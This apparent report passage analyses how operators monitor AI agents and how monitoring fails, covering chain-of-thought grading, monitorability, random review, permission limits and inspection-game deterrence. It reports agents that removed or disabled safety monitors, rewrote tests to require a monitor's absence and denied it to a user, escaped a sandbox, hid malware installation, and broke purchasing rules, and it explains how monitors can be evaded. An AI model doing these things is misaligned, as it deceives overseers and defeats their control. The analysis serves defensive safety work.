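The last row produces the most repaired agents, but it also makes the firm more than three times as likely to put a probing agent into service as it would be with a single test, and neither measure can detect that agent. The single test is meant to expose problems, and agents often fail it. The firm then has to look for the cause, because resuming the edits until the agent passes would turn the reserved measure into a target.

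Publishing a test makes it harder to reserve it for evaluation. OpenAI has released datasets and code for testing how easily monitors can detect a model's misbehaviour, so that other developers can report comparable results. Later models may train on those tests. Some of the evaluations use private or restricted data, which reduces that risk.

Outside assessors could also hold tests that the developer never sees. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research will examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight, and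 will have access to records of training interventions. None of the four had published findings when the agreements were announced.

### When the monitor enters the reward

Reinforcement learning applies far more pressure than an engineer with a prompt. The model attempts tasks a very large number of times, a grader (often another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an alarm lowers the score, training favours any behaviour that avoids the alarm. In experiments published in 2025, OpenAI found that penalising a model for signs of misbehaviour that a monitor detected in its reasoning could hide the misbehaviour without ending it.

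The remedy is to keep alarms out of the reward and keep the chain of thought away from automated graders. OpenAI follows this practice, but it discovered that graders had been able to read chains of thought in some of its training after it built a system that scans training runs for such access. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses this discovery. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake with three models, in 8% of their training episodes.

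OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' results stayed fairly constant on OpenAI's tests of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions). The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused.

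The remaining concern is that a model could learn to leave rarely mentioned harmful goals out of its reasoning while its average monitorability stayed the same. Suppose it mentions such a goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes it only then. The penalty would apply to 15 attempts in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%. Public evidence cannot rule this out, partly because OpenAI does not disclose how much training it does.

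Preventing graders from seeing a model's reasoning may not be enough. Redwood Research points out that training on a model's outputs alone can change its chain of thought, and that companies train new models partly on the outputs of old ones. A habit of leaving things out of the reasoning could therefore pass from one model to the next even if no grader reads it.

### Fewer alarms from a model that is harder to monitor

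In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word, only 0.3% of the time when the chain of thought was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI took this as a good sign, since a model that cannot control its reasoning can hardly disguise it.

By September the company was less confident. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the company's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Most of this evidence comes from tests that included such instructions, so it shows more about what the model can do than about what it tends to do.

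This decline can happen without anyone training Astra against a monitor. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers link it to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing, as well as to growing ability. They also found that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

The same overview reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Fewer flags can mean better behaviour or a weaker monitor, because, leaving false alarms aside,

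number of flags = number of bad sessions × detection rate

A monitor that detects 90% of bad sessions will raise 100 flags for about 111 of them, but only 50 if its detection rate falls to 45%. Nothing published suggests that detection fell that far for Astra, and OpenAI also found fewer destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and workplace tests, so some of the improvement is probably real. But if detection fell from 90% to just 70%, a 50% drop in flags would mean only a 36% drop in bad sessions.

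A tester can estimate a monitor's miss rate by planting sessions with known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags all of 60 planted faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind is below 5%, with 95% confidence. The tester should keep the planted sessions out of the baseline, where they would widen the limits, and out of training, where the agent might learn to recognise them. The faults should also vary and come from someone who does not tune the monitor. Even then, real misbehaviour may be harder to detect than anything a tester invents, so the measured miss rate is probably too low.

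Developers need to repeat the test after a repair. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system that could have left agents' actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

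OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, which should reveal any decline earlier. But a company that repeatedly picks training methods by their monitorability score is optimising that score, which may make it a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law). The score should therefore exclude some of the planted faults.

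### How the people around the agent adapt

Oversight can also weaken while the agent stays the same. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford, the non-profit SaferAI and elsewhere, examines how this might happen at a company that uses AI agents to write its own code. Part of the analysis uses a safety-engineering method that looks for ways ordinary variations in people's work can combine into a hazard without any single part failing. The researchers used public documents to model a generic company, with functions such as writing code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy.

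The company may remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. This is a reasonable way to reduce the number of alarms people have to read, but it removes protection against rare events. A rule against something that happens on average once in five years would catch nothing in 82% of years. Before removing a rule, the company can test it with a planted fault. If the rule misses the fault, the company has learned why it never caught anything. If the rule catches the fault, its record suggests that the event is rare, and the company can weigh the possible harm against the burden of the false alarms.

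A new model creates a gap in monitoring because the monitor's settings still fit the previous model. Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may start using a model internally before it has finished testing it or built suitable monitors. In Şenol's experiments, alarm rules tuned on one model did poorly on others, which suggests that the gap can be large. Besides re-approving the baseline, the company should therefore repeat its planted-fault tests before the new model starts work. OpenAI already requires an alignment evaluation before it uses a model such as Astra internally, and a test of the monitors could be a similar requirement.

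Small adjustments are harder to notice. Permission exceptions accumulate, and the rules for code review stay the same while the amount of code grows. Because the same teams set permissions, review rules and alarm limits, pressure to work faster can loosen all of them together. If the invented firm raised its limit of 25 domains by 5% ten times, the limit would reach about 41, though each increase would look trivial to the person who approved it.

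The firm should therefore require a written reason for each change of limit, and show beside it how far the limit has moved in total since it was first set. "We added 40 suppliers" is a good reason because someone can check it against the supplier list, while "too many alarms" is good only if someone has reviewed those alarms and found them false. The firm should also make someone responsible for the limits. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks describe systems that enforce policies but not who keeps the policies up to date, and that code review checks individual changes rather than their combined effect. They want companies to report measures such as the number and age of permission exceptions and the time from an alert to an intervention, with full details going only to a designated auditor.

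### When agents write the tests

Coding agents can also change the standard people use to judge them. After a person or program accepts an agent's code, the agent reads that code as context for later tasks. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues argue that if the agent has a consistent bias, the bias can become part of the tests that should detect it. An unusual action then looks normal because it matches the rest of the code.

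In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much faster case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a GPT-6 Astra agent that removed the safety monitor while copying part of one software project into another. The agent also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent, so the new test would have treated the safe arrangement as an error. When the user asked, the agent denied having removed the monitor. This was a single change during one task, so it does not confirm the gradual process that Carlucci and colleagues describe, but it shows that an agent-written test can reverse what counts as normal.

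The defence is to keep the tests for monitoring where the agent cannot edit them, and to check from outside the project that each running job has a monitor. OpenAI has updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require evidence of adequate monitoring for every category of work and to automatically shut down any work that lacks it.

Agents usually explain the code they submit, and Carlucci and colleagues expect reviewers to look for confirmation of the explanation instead of judging the code independently. AI reviewers may have a similar weakness. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does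 not explain the difference or give the number of records compared, and other research has found cases where the reasoning helped. Still, it makes sense for a reviewer to judge the actions first and read the explanation afterwards.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how companies intend to operate, without observing the work, and they have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice. Their method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls.

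### Correcting the cause

Alarms must be able to influence the agent, because a developer who finds misbehaviour has to correct it. Leaving a known fault in place to protect the monitor would defeat the monitor's purpose. The developer can still choose how the alarm leads to the correction.

Developers who train against an alarm use it to score the agent's attempts, so training reinforces anything that keeps the alarm from going off. Developers who correct the cause use the alarm only to start an investigation. They work out why the agent misbehaved, change that, and check the result with measures that played no part in the repair. Clarifying one instruction uses the alarm once, while applying a penalty over a million training attempts gives the model far more opportunity to learn what the monitor misses.

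In a second case, on 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off safety alerts after a researcher had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). If the instruction was the cause, OpenAI could state that it does not cover automatic alerts and remove the agent's permission to change who receives them. If OpenAI instead lowered the reward whenever a reviewer found the agent reasoning about its monitor, the agent might learn to switch off alerts without mentioning the monitor in its reasoning.

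Correcting the behavior is difficult because developers often don't know its cause. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for either October case. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have a tendency to evade it, and those causes need different corrections. Help Net Security reports that the company plans to build paired evaluations, rerun agents repeatedly from the same point to see what they do, and examine the models' internal activity. Writing down a prediction before each repair would help. For example, if the chat instruction was the cause, agents with a clearer instruction should leave the alerts on, and agents on unrelated tasks should never have switched them off.

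Without a diagnosis, the developer can still restrict what the agent is able to do, which doesn't depend on the agent learning anything. Guessing repeatedly at the cause is riskier. A developer who tries ten explanations and keeps the first repair after which the alarm stays quiet is repeating the cycle that the price-collecting firm went through.

Sometimes only further training will change the behaviour. The reward should then depend on what happened, not on what a monitor detects in the agent's reasoning. For example, it could depend on whether a record the agent cannot alter shows that the monitor was still running at the end of the task. Training on outcomes can also change the reasoning, and the old detection rate was measured before that training, so the developer has to run the planted-fault tests again.

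## What can a monitor still detect if the agent tries to avoid it?

A monitor can still detect an agent that tries to avoid it if the misbehaviour happens repeatedly or shows up in something the agent cannot control. The monitor will probably miss a single harmful act that looks ordinary, so operators have to prevent such acts by limiting what the agent can do.

Training against alarms can produce an agent that avoids a monitor by accident. An agent can also avoid a monitor deliberately, changing its behavior because of the monitor, possibly within one task. This doesn't require human-like motives. An agent that pursues a goal and has evidence that alarms get in the way may choose a way to reach the goal that sets off fewer alarms.

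### What avoidance requires

To avoid a monitor on purpose, an agent has to suspect it is being watched, have some idea what the monitor measures, and control its behaviour well enough to stay within the monitor's limits. Current models can easily come to suspect monitoring, but the evidence that they can do the other two is weaker.

*Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (2026) treats suspicion as a belief that an agent updates on evidence such as a blocked action or a timeout. It separates this belief from what the model does and writes. A model may notice a monitor without changing its behaviour or mentioning the monitor in its reasoning, so an operator who searches chains of thought for mentions of a monitor will undercount the agents that have noticed. Interventions can also reveal the monitor, since each blocked action is a clue. A silent monitor gives fewer clues, but only until somebody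 acts on its findings.

An agent that knows a rule can still fail to stay within it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models acted as sellers and lost reputation when complaints exceeded a tolerated margin. A model told to stay just inside the margin far exceeded it, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%. It had a motive to comply but could not judge how much dishonesty the rule allowed.

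Most evidence on models' self-control comes from tests of their chain of thought. In an OpenAI-led study described in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, 13 models followed instructions about their own reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) likewise reported that models struggle to suppress information even when instructed to. But the 13 models were GPT-5.2 and earlier or comparable systems, and OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor. The tests also measured control over text, whereas an out-of-band monitor counts actions, which may be easier for a model to control.

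Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software and then hide the evidence, without specific instructions to do either. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. *Rogue AI agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher about what appears to be the same test, reports that standard security monitoring caught the behaviour. The test was deliberately permissive, with internet access allowed and the provider's cyber safeguards off. This is one case in which ordinary monitoring detected an agent that tried to hide its actions, and a successful attempt would not have appeared in the report.

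### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and someone who gains by breaking the rules. Researchers have used it to study arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. The basic calculation comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described crime as a choice between expected gains and expected losses. If p is the probability of a review that finds the violation, L the loss that follows, and g the gain, the threat deters a rational violator when

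p × L > g

With p = 5% and a gain of $1,000, the loss has to exceed $20,000. (This assumes that the violator keeps the gain either way. If detection cancels the gain, the condition is p × L > (1 − p) × g, which is almost the same when p is small.)

Real reviewers make mistakes, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models that include them. Let α be the probability that a review wrongly accuses someone who has behaved well, and β the probability that it misses a real violation. If a wrongful accusation costs as much as a correct one, the condition becomes

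p × (1 − β − α) × L > g

With β = 20% and α = 5%, the loss has to be about 27 times the gain instead of 20 times. False alarms weaken deterrence because an agent that behaves well can still be penalised.

The inspector also has a choice to make. If the inspector never reviews, the other side will violate, and if the inspector reviews everything, the other side will comply and the reviews will be wasted effort. The usual solution is for each side to act at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this to an AI model that solves problems and a second model that audits the answers. Leaving out the cost of false accusations, their equilibrium is

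probability of review = g / L

probability of violation = cost of a review / value of catching a violation

Suppose a violator gains $1,000 from a violation and loses $50,000 if caught. A review costs the inspector $50, and catching a violation is worth $1,000 to the inspector. The inspector then reviews 2% of the time, and the violator violates 5% of the time. A harsher penalty weakens the inspector's incentive to review, so doubling the loss to $100,000 cuts reviews to 1%. This saves the inspector money, but violations stay at 5%.

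Committing to a review rate avoids this problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who announces a random schedule and has to keep to it. The inspected party then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A firm could commit by having software pick sessions for review at a rate no manager can lower, since managers will want to save money by cutting reviews during a long quiet period.

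In von Stengel's game, the violator can count the inspector's visits and so knows when none remain. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use in five days, and the violator loses as much from a detected violation as it gains from a successful one. The inspector's best schedule then gives each of the first four days a one-in-six chance of being the visit day and the last day a one-in-three chance. Once the visit has happened, the violator faces no risk for the rest of the week. A firm with a weekly quota of reviews has the same weakness if an agent can tell when the quota is used up. Selecting each session for review independently is safer, because a review on Monday then does not make one on Tuesday less likely.

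### Does an agent have anything to lose?

A person who steals from an employer risks a job, money and possibly prison. L is much less clear for an AI agent. Operators can end its session, withdraw its permissions or retrain the model, but these are losses to the agent only if they frustrate its goals. An agent whose goals end with the current task loses little from a penalty next week, while one with longer-lasting goals could lose more but would also have more reason to resist shutdown.

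Agarwal and colleagues avoid the question by using "incentive" only for a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely. Penalties in this sense work by changing the model, whether or not it expects them. They can't do this once training has stopped, and during training they bring back the problem of rewarding any behaviour that doesn't trigger the alarm.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct test of deterrence. It gave twelve language models acting as purchasing agents a rule that purchases over $1,000 must come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some prompts added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400.

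| Model | Chose a certified supplier, no fine mentioned | With a small fine and an unlikely audit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Five other models | 100% | 100% |

Mentioning the fine lowered compliance in seven models and raised it in none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres in which fining parents for late collection led more of them to come late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Under the formula, the fine also gives no reason to comply, because $2,400 would not exceed the saving even if the fine were certain.

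Large penalties worked better on some models than on others. With a fine of $7,200, complying has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of an audit is above one in three. When the prompt set this fine, called an audit "likely" and described the rule as optional, four models complied in every trial, but Gemini 3 Flash complied in only 18%.

The company would have paid the fine in this experiment, so the study measures how models weigh an employer's costs and does not show that they have anything to lose themselves. Most of the models were also smaller than today's leading systems. The study still gives operators a practical reason to state a prohibition plainly without saying how weakly they enforce it. The models mostly broke the rule openly, mentioning it in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 cases, though nothing in the set-up rewarded hiding it.

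Deterrence is weakest in the most serious cases. If an agent could permanently escape its operators' control, the gain might outweigh any realistic penalty, and operators could not penalize the agent once it had escaped. Operators therefore have better reason to use random review to detect misbehavior than to deter it.

### What random review catches

An agent can keep an alarm quiet by looking normal, but it cannot influence a random draw. Suppose a firm reviews 5% of sessions, chosen independently, and the reviewer recognises every violation. The chance of catching an agent at least once in n sessions with a violation is

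1 − 0.95^n

This is 5% for one violation, 51% for 14 and 95% for 59. The numbers grow quickly with a weaker review, as the table shows.

| Chance of catching one violation | Violations until a 50% chance of a catch | Until a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (5% reviewed, reviewer recognises all) | 14 | 59 |
| 4% (5% reviewed, reviewer recognises 80%) | 17 | 74 |
| 2.5% (5% reviewed, reviewer recognises half) | 28 | 119 |
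| 0.1% (0.1% reviewed, reviewer recognises all) | 693 | 2,995 |

The last row is closer to what human reviewers can manage. In the earlier example of a million sessions a month, reviewing 5% at ten minutes each would take about 8,300 hours a month, or about 50 full-time reviewers. One full-time reviewer could cover about 0.1%. A firm that wants to review 5% therefore needs AI reviewers, which may recognise fewer violations and share the agent's blind spots. OpenAI sends a random 5% sample of unflagged activity to an AI reviewer.

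The calculation counts sessions, so 14 violations in a single session give the review only one chance to catch them. Copies of an agent can help the reviewer. If 59 copies of the same model each commit one violation, the chance of finding at least one is again 95%, and finding one is a reason to examine all the other copies.

The draw of sessions for review has to be independent of anything the agent reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested this with a simulated rational agent that reported how much each factor had influenced an answer. When audits concentrated on the factors it reported as most influential, the agent's best strategy was to report 36.9% of the factors as having no influence. When audits did not depend on the report, its best strategy was complete honesty. A mixed rule, with 10% of the auditing independent of the report, restored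 about 98% of truthful reporting. Real language models adapted much less unless they had a table of the rewards, so the result shows more about agents' incentives than about how today's agents behave. It suggests that a firm can direct most reviews at suspicious or high-risk sessions as long as it keeps some for a blind draw.

Random review is unlikely to stop a single grave act. At the 5% rate, it misses the act 95% of the time, and when it does catch the act, it is usually too late. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI reviewed almost all of its internal coding agents' traffic, but about 30 minutes afterwards. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week, and a risk score could arrive after the company had accepted the code.

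### Limits that do not depend on history

An operator has to use fixed rules to stop such an act before it happens. A firm can deny the price-collecting agent access to the customer list, require a person's approval for any payment above $500, and close every network route except the one through the gateway. These limits aren't based on the agent's past behavior, so it can't shift them through gradual change, as it could a rolling baseline. They also don't require anyone to work out what the agent intends.

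Lu argues that such rules should hold even against an agent more capable than its supervisors, because checking one narrow safety condition, such as whether a network route is closed, can be much easier than solving the agent's task. This reasoning does not apply to conditions that are hard to specify, such as whether code contains subtle sabotage. Lu adds that controls must stay effective even if an agent recognises the monitor and changes its behaviour.

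Limits and random review also strengthen each other. If a limit caps the damage of one act at M, and a review catches each act with probability q, the average damage up to and including the first act it catches is

M / q

With payments capped at $500 and a 5% chance of catching each improper one, the expected loss up to the first catch is $10,000. With a cap of $50,000, it is $1 million. Cutting the cap tenfold reduces the expected loss as much as reviewing ten times as many payments, and usually costs less. A second cap, on the monthly total, limits the loss if the agent goes uncaught for longer than expected. The formula assumes that somebody stops the agent at the first catch and that the firm can estimate M. Neither assumption holds well for an agent that gains administrator rights, because the damage then depends on everything it does with them.

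Limits on what an agent can do can also fail, as when OpenAI's agents got past their sandbox's isolation through flaws in a service they were allowed to use. A useful agent also needs some permissions that it could misuse, so restricting its permissions doesn't remove the need to monitor how it uses them.

### The detection floor

Some changes inside a model will be too small for a monitor to detect, however closely it compares the model's outputs. Nagaraj proves a version of this in an August 2026 preprint, for a model that keeps learning while in use and an outside validator who tests it on a secret set of inputs.

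The validator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs before and after a change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Let D(ΔW) be the divergence after a change ΔW in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Let δ be the smallest divergence that the test can tell apart from noise. The theorem states that for every δ above zero there is a radius r above zero such that

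if the size of ΔW is less than r, then D(ΔW) < δ

The proof relies on the outputs varying continuously with the weights. Unchanged weights give a divergence of zero, so a small enough change in any direction gives a divergence below any chosen δ. No choice of test inputs therefore removes the floor on detectable changes.

A small demonstration used a classifier with 24 parameters and a threshold of 0.001. All 20 changes of size 0.01 stayed below the threshold, and none of the 20 changes of size 0.05 did.

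The theorem does not give the size of the floor, which might be negligible. Nagaraj derives no formula for r or for how fast it shrinks as the test improves, and the demonstration is far too small to suggest a value for a large model.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether a change below the floor matters, so it doesn't show that monitoring is hopeless or that the changes it misses are harmless. In the small classifier, the only completely invisible changes left all its behaviour the same. But the test covers only the inputs in the secret set, and Nagaraj warns that a set which leaves out some kinds of input will miss drift on those inputs. A change could therefore have a tiny effect on the test and a serious one in an untested situation.

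In Nagaraj's analysis, a firm tries to evade detection to avoid the cost of having its model validated again. The firm trains the model and supplies the telemetry, whereas an AI agent normally does neither. An agent can also misbehave without any change to its weights. When a model is not supposed to learn in use, the operator can avoid this floor altogether by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights with the approved one.

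### Does avoidance defeat monitoring or restrain the agent?

Pessimists about behavioural monitoring argue that it fails against the most dangerous agents. Operators measure a monitor's detection rate on agents that were not avoiding it, or on faults that testers invented. An agent capable of causing a loss of control is also likely to be better at noticing and adjusting to monitors, so the measured rate is least reliable for such an agent. More testing may not settle the matter. *Loss of oversight*, a survey of expert opinion, reports disagreement over whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave are meaningful, and over whether training a model to support oversight would carry over to deployment.

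The opposing view is that an agent which has to look normal cannot do very much. Nagaraj calls the likely outcome "bounded leakage": small changes slip through between audits, while larger ones are detectable. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* reaches a similar result for a perfectly calculating seller, one that stays exactly at the tolerated complaint rate. If a false description draws a complaint with probability d, an honest one with probability f, and the platform tolerates a complaint rate of f × (1 + m), it follows that the largest share of false descriptions is

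m × f / (d − f)

With f = 5% and m = 20%, the seller can lie in 1.3% of descriptions when buyers complain about 80% of the false ones, and in 20% when they complain about 10%. When they complain about only 6%, the seller can lie every time, because the monitor can no longer use complaints to tell lies from noise. Monitoring therefore restrains the seller when the signal responds strongly to harm, but a count of domains barely changes when a customer list is leaked.

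Theory about adversaries who know the alarm limits gives only modest support to the optimists. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proves that if interventions penalize an adversary by more than it gains, the long-run share of compromised interactions stays below 100%, which still allows a share of 99%. In 87,480 simulated runs with simple agents rather than language models, the system did better than the theorem requires, but it typically reduced compromised interactions by 11.9% compared with ordinary training. The median delay before detection was 71 steps, and a quarter of detections took more than 177.

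Which side is right depends on how much an agent must do to cause the harm. Suppose a firm allows its agent to send at most 5 megabytes a day to unfamiliar domains. Copying a 2-gigabyte database then takes at least 400 days. If the firm reviews a random 5% of days, even a reviewer who recognises the copying only one time in ten has an 87% chance of finding it before the agent finishes. A weak review can work here because the agent has to copy slowly to look normal. But the agent could send a 1-megabyte customer list within a day, and the same review would miss it 99.5% of the time.

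The optimists are therefore right that a monitor can still detect bulk copying, heavy use of computing and long campaigns of probing, but it can miss small harmful actions, as the pessimists argue. Stealing one password or changing one set of privileges could also be enough to let an agent escape its limits. July's events at OpenAI included both kinds of activity, with weeks of heavy traffic and a few decisive gains in access.

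### Assessing a combined defence

A combined defence would use firm permissions, several independent measures, random review and periodic deep audits. The permissions are meant to prevent harms that take only a few actions, and the other three are for finding harm that the permissions still allow.

Independent measures help because an agent would have to keep all of them normal at once. If one monitor misses 30% of planted faults and another misses 20%, the usual calculation assumes the misses are unrelated and gives a 6% chance that both miss. The chance could be as high as 20% if an agent deliberately avoids both, because the misses would then coincide. Operators should plan for the higher figure unless the measures fail for different reasons. For that reason, monitoring traffic at the network exit and comparing the agent's reports with the warehouse ledger is better than counting traffic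 in two ways.

The agent's reasoning is worth monitoring even though it is in-band. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed those with access only to actions. An operator can treat suspicious reasoning as evidence of a problem, even though its absence doesn't show that the agent is safe.

How the system responds between alarms also matters. In the simulated marketplace, a CUSUM rule that penalised sellers only when it crossed its limit did worse than a penalty that grew with every excess complaint, because the overshooting seller could keep profiting until the next alarm. On the study's measure, that seller reached 0.52 to 0.71 under CUSUM and 0.24 to 0.35 under the continuous penalty. An agent's permissions could similarly tighten in small steps as suspicious signs build up, though the analogy with a reputation penalty for sellers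 is loose and the steps would also slow honest agents.

A deep audit examines what routine monitoring does not: the model's weights, the agent's memory, its credentials, and every task it has scheduled. Nagaraj suggests setting the frequency by

audits per year = fastest plausible hidden change per year / largest change the operator will tolerate

If hidden changes could amount to 12 units a year and the operator tolerates 3 between audits, four audits a year are enough. The formula is cautious because it assumes that small changes all add up in one direction. But nobody can observe the rate of hidden change, so the schedule is only as reliable as the estimate of that rate. An audit can show that the weights or memory have changed, but there is no established method for predicting from a model's weights what it will do in an untested situation.
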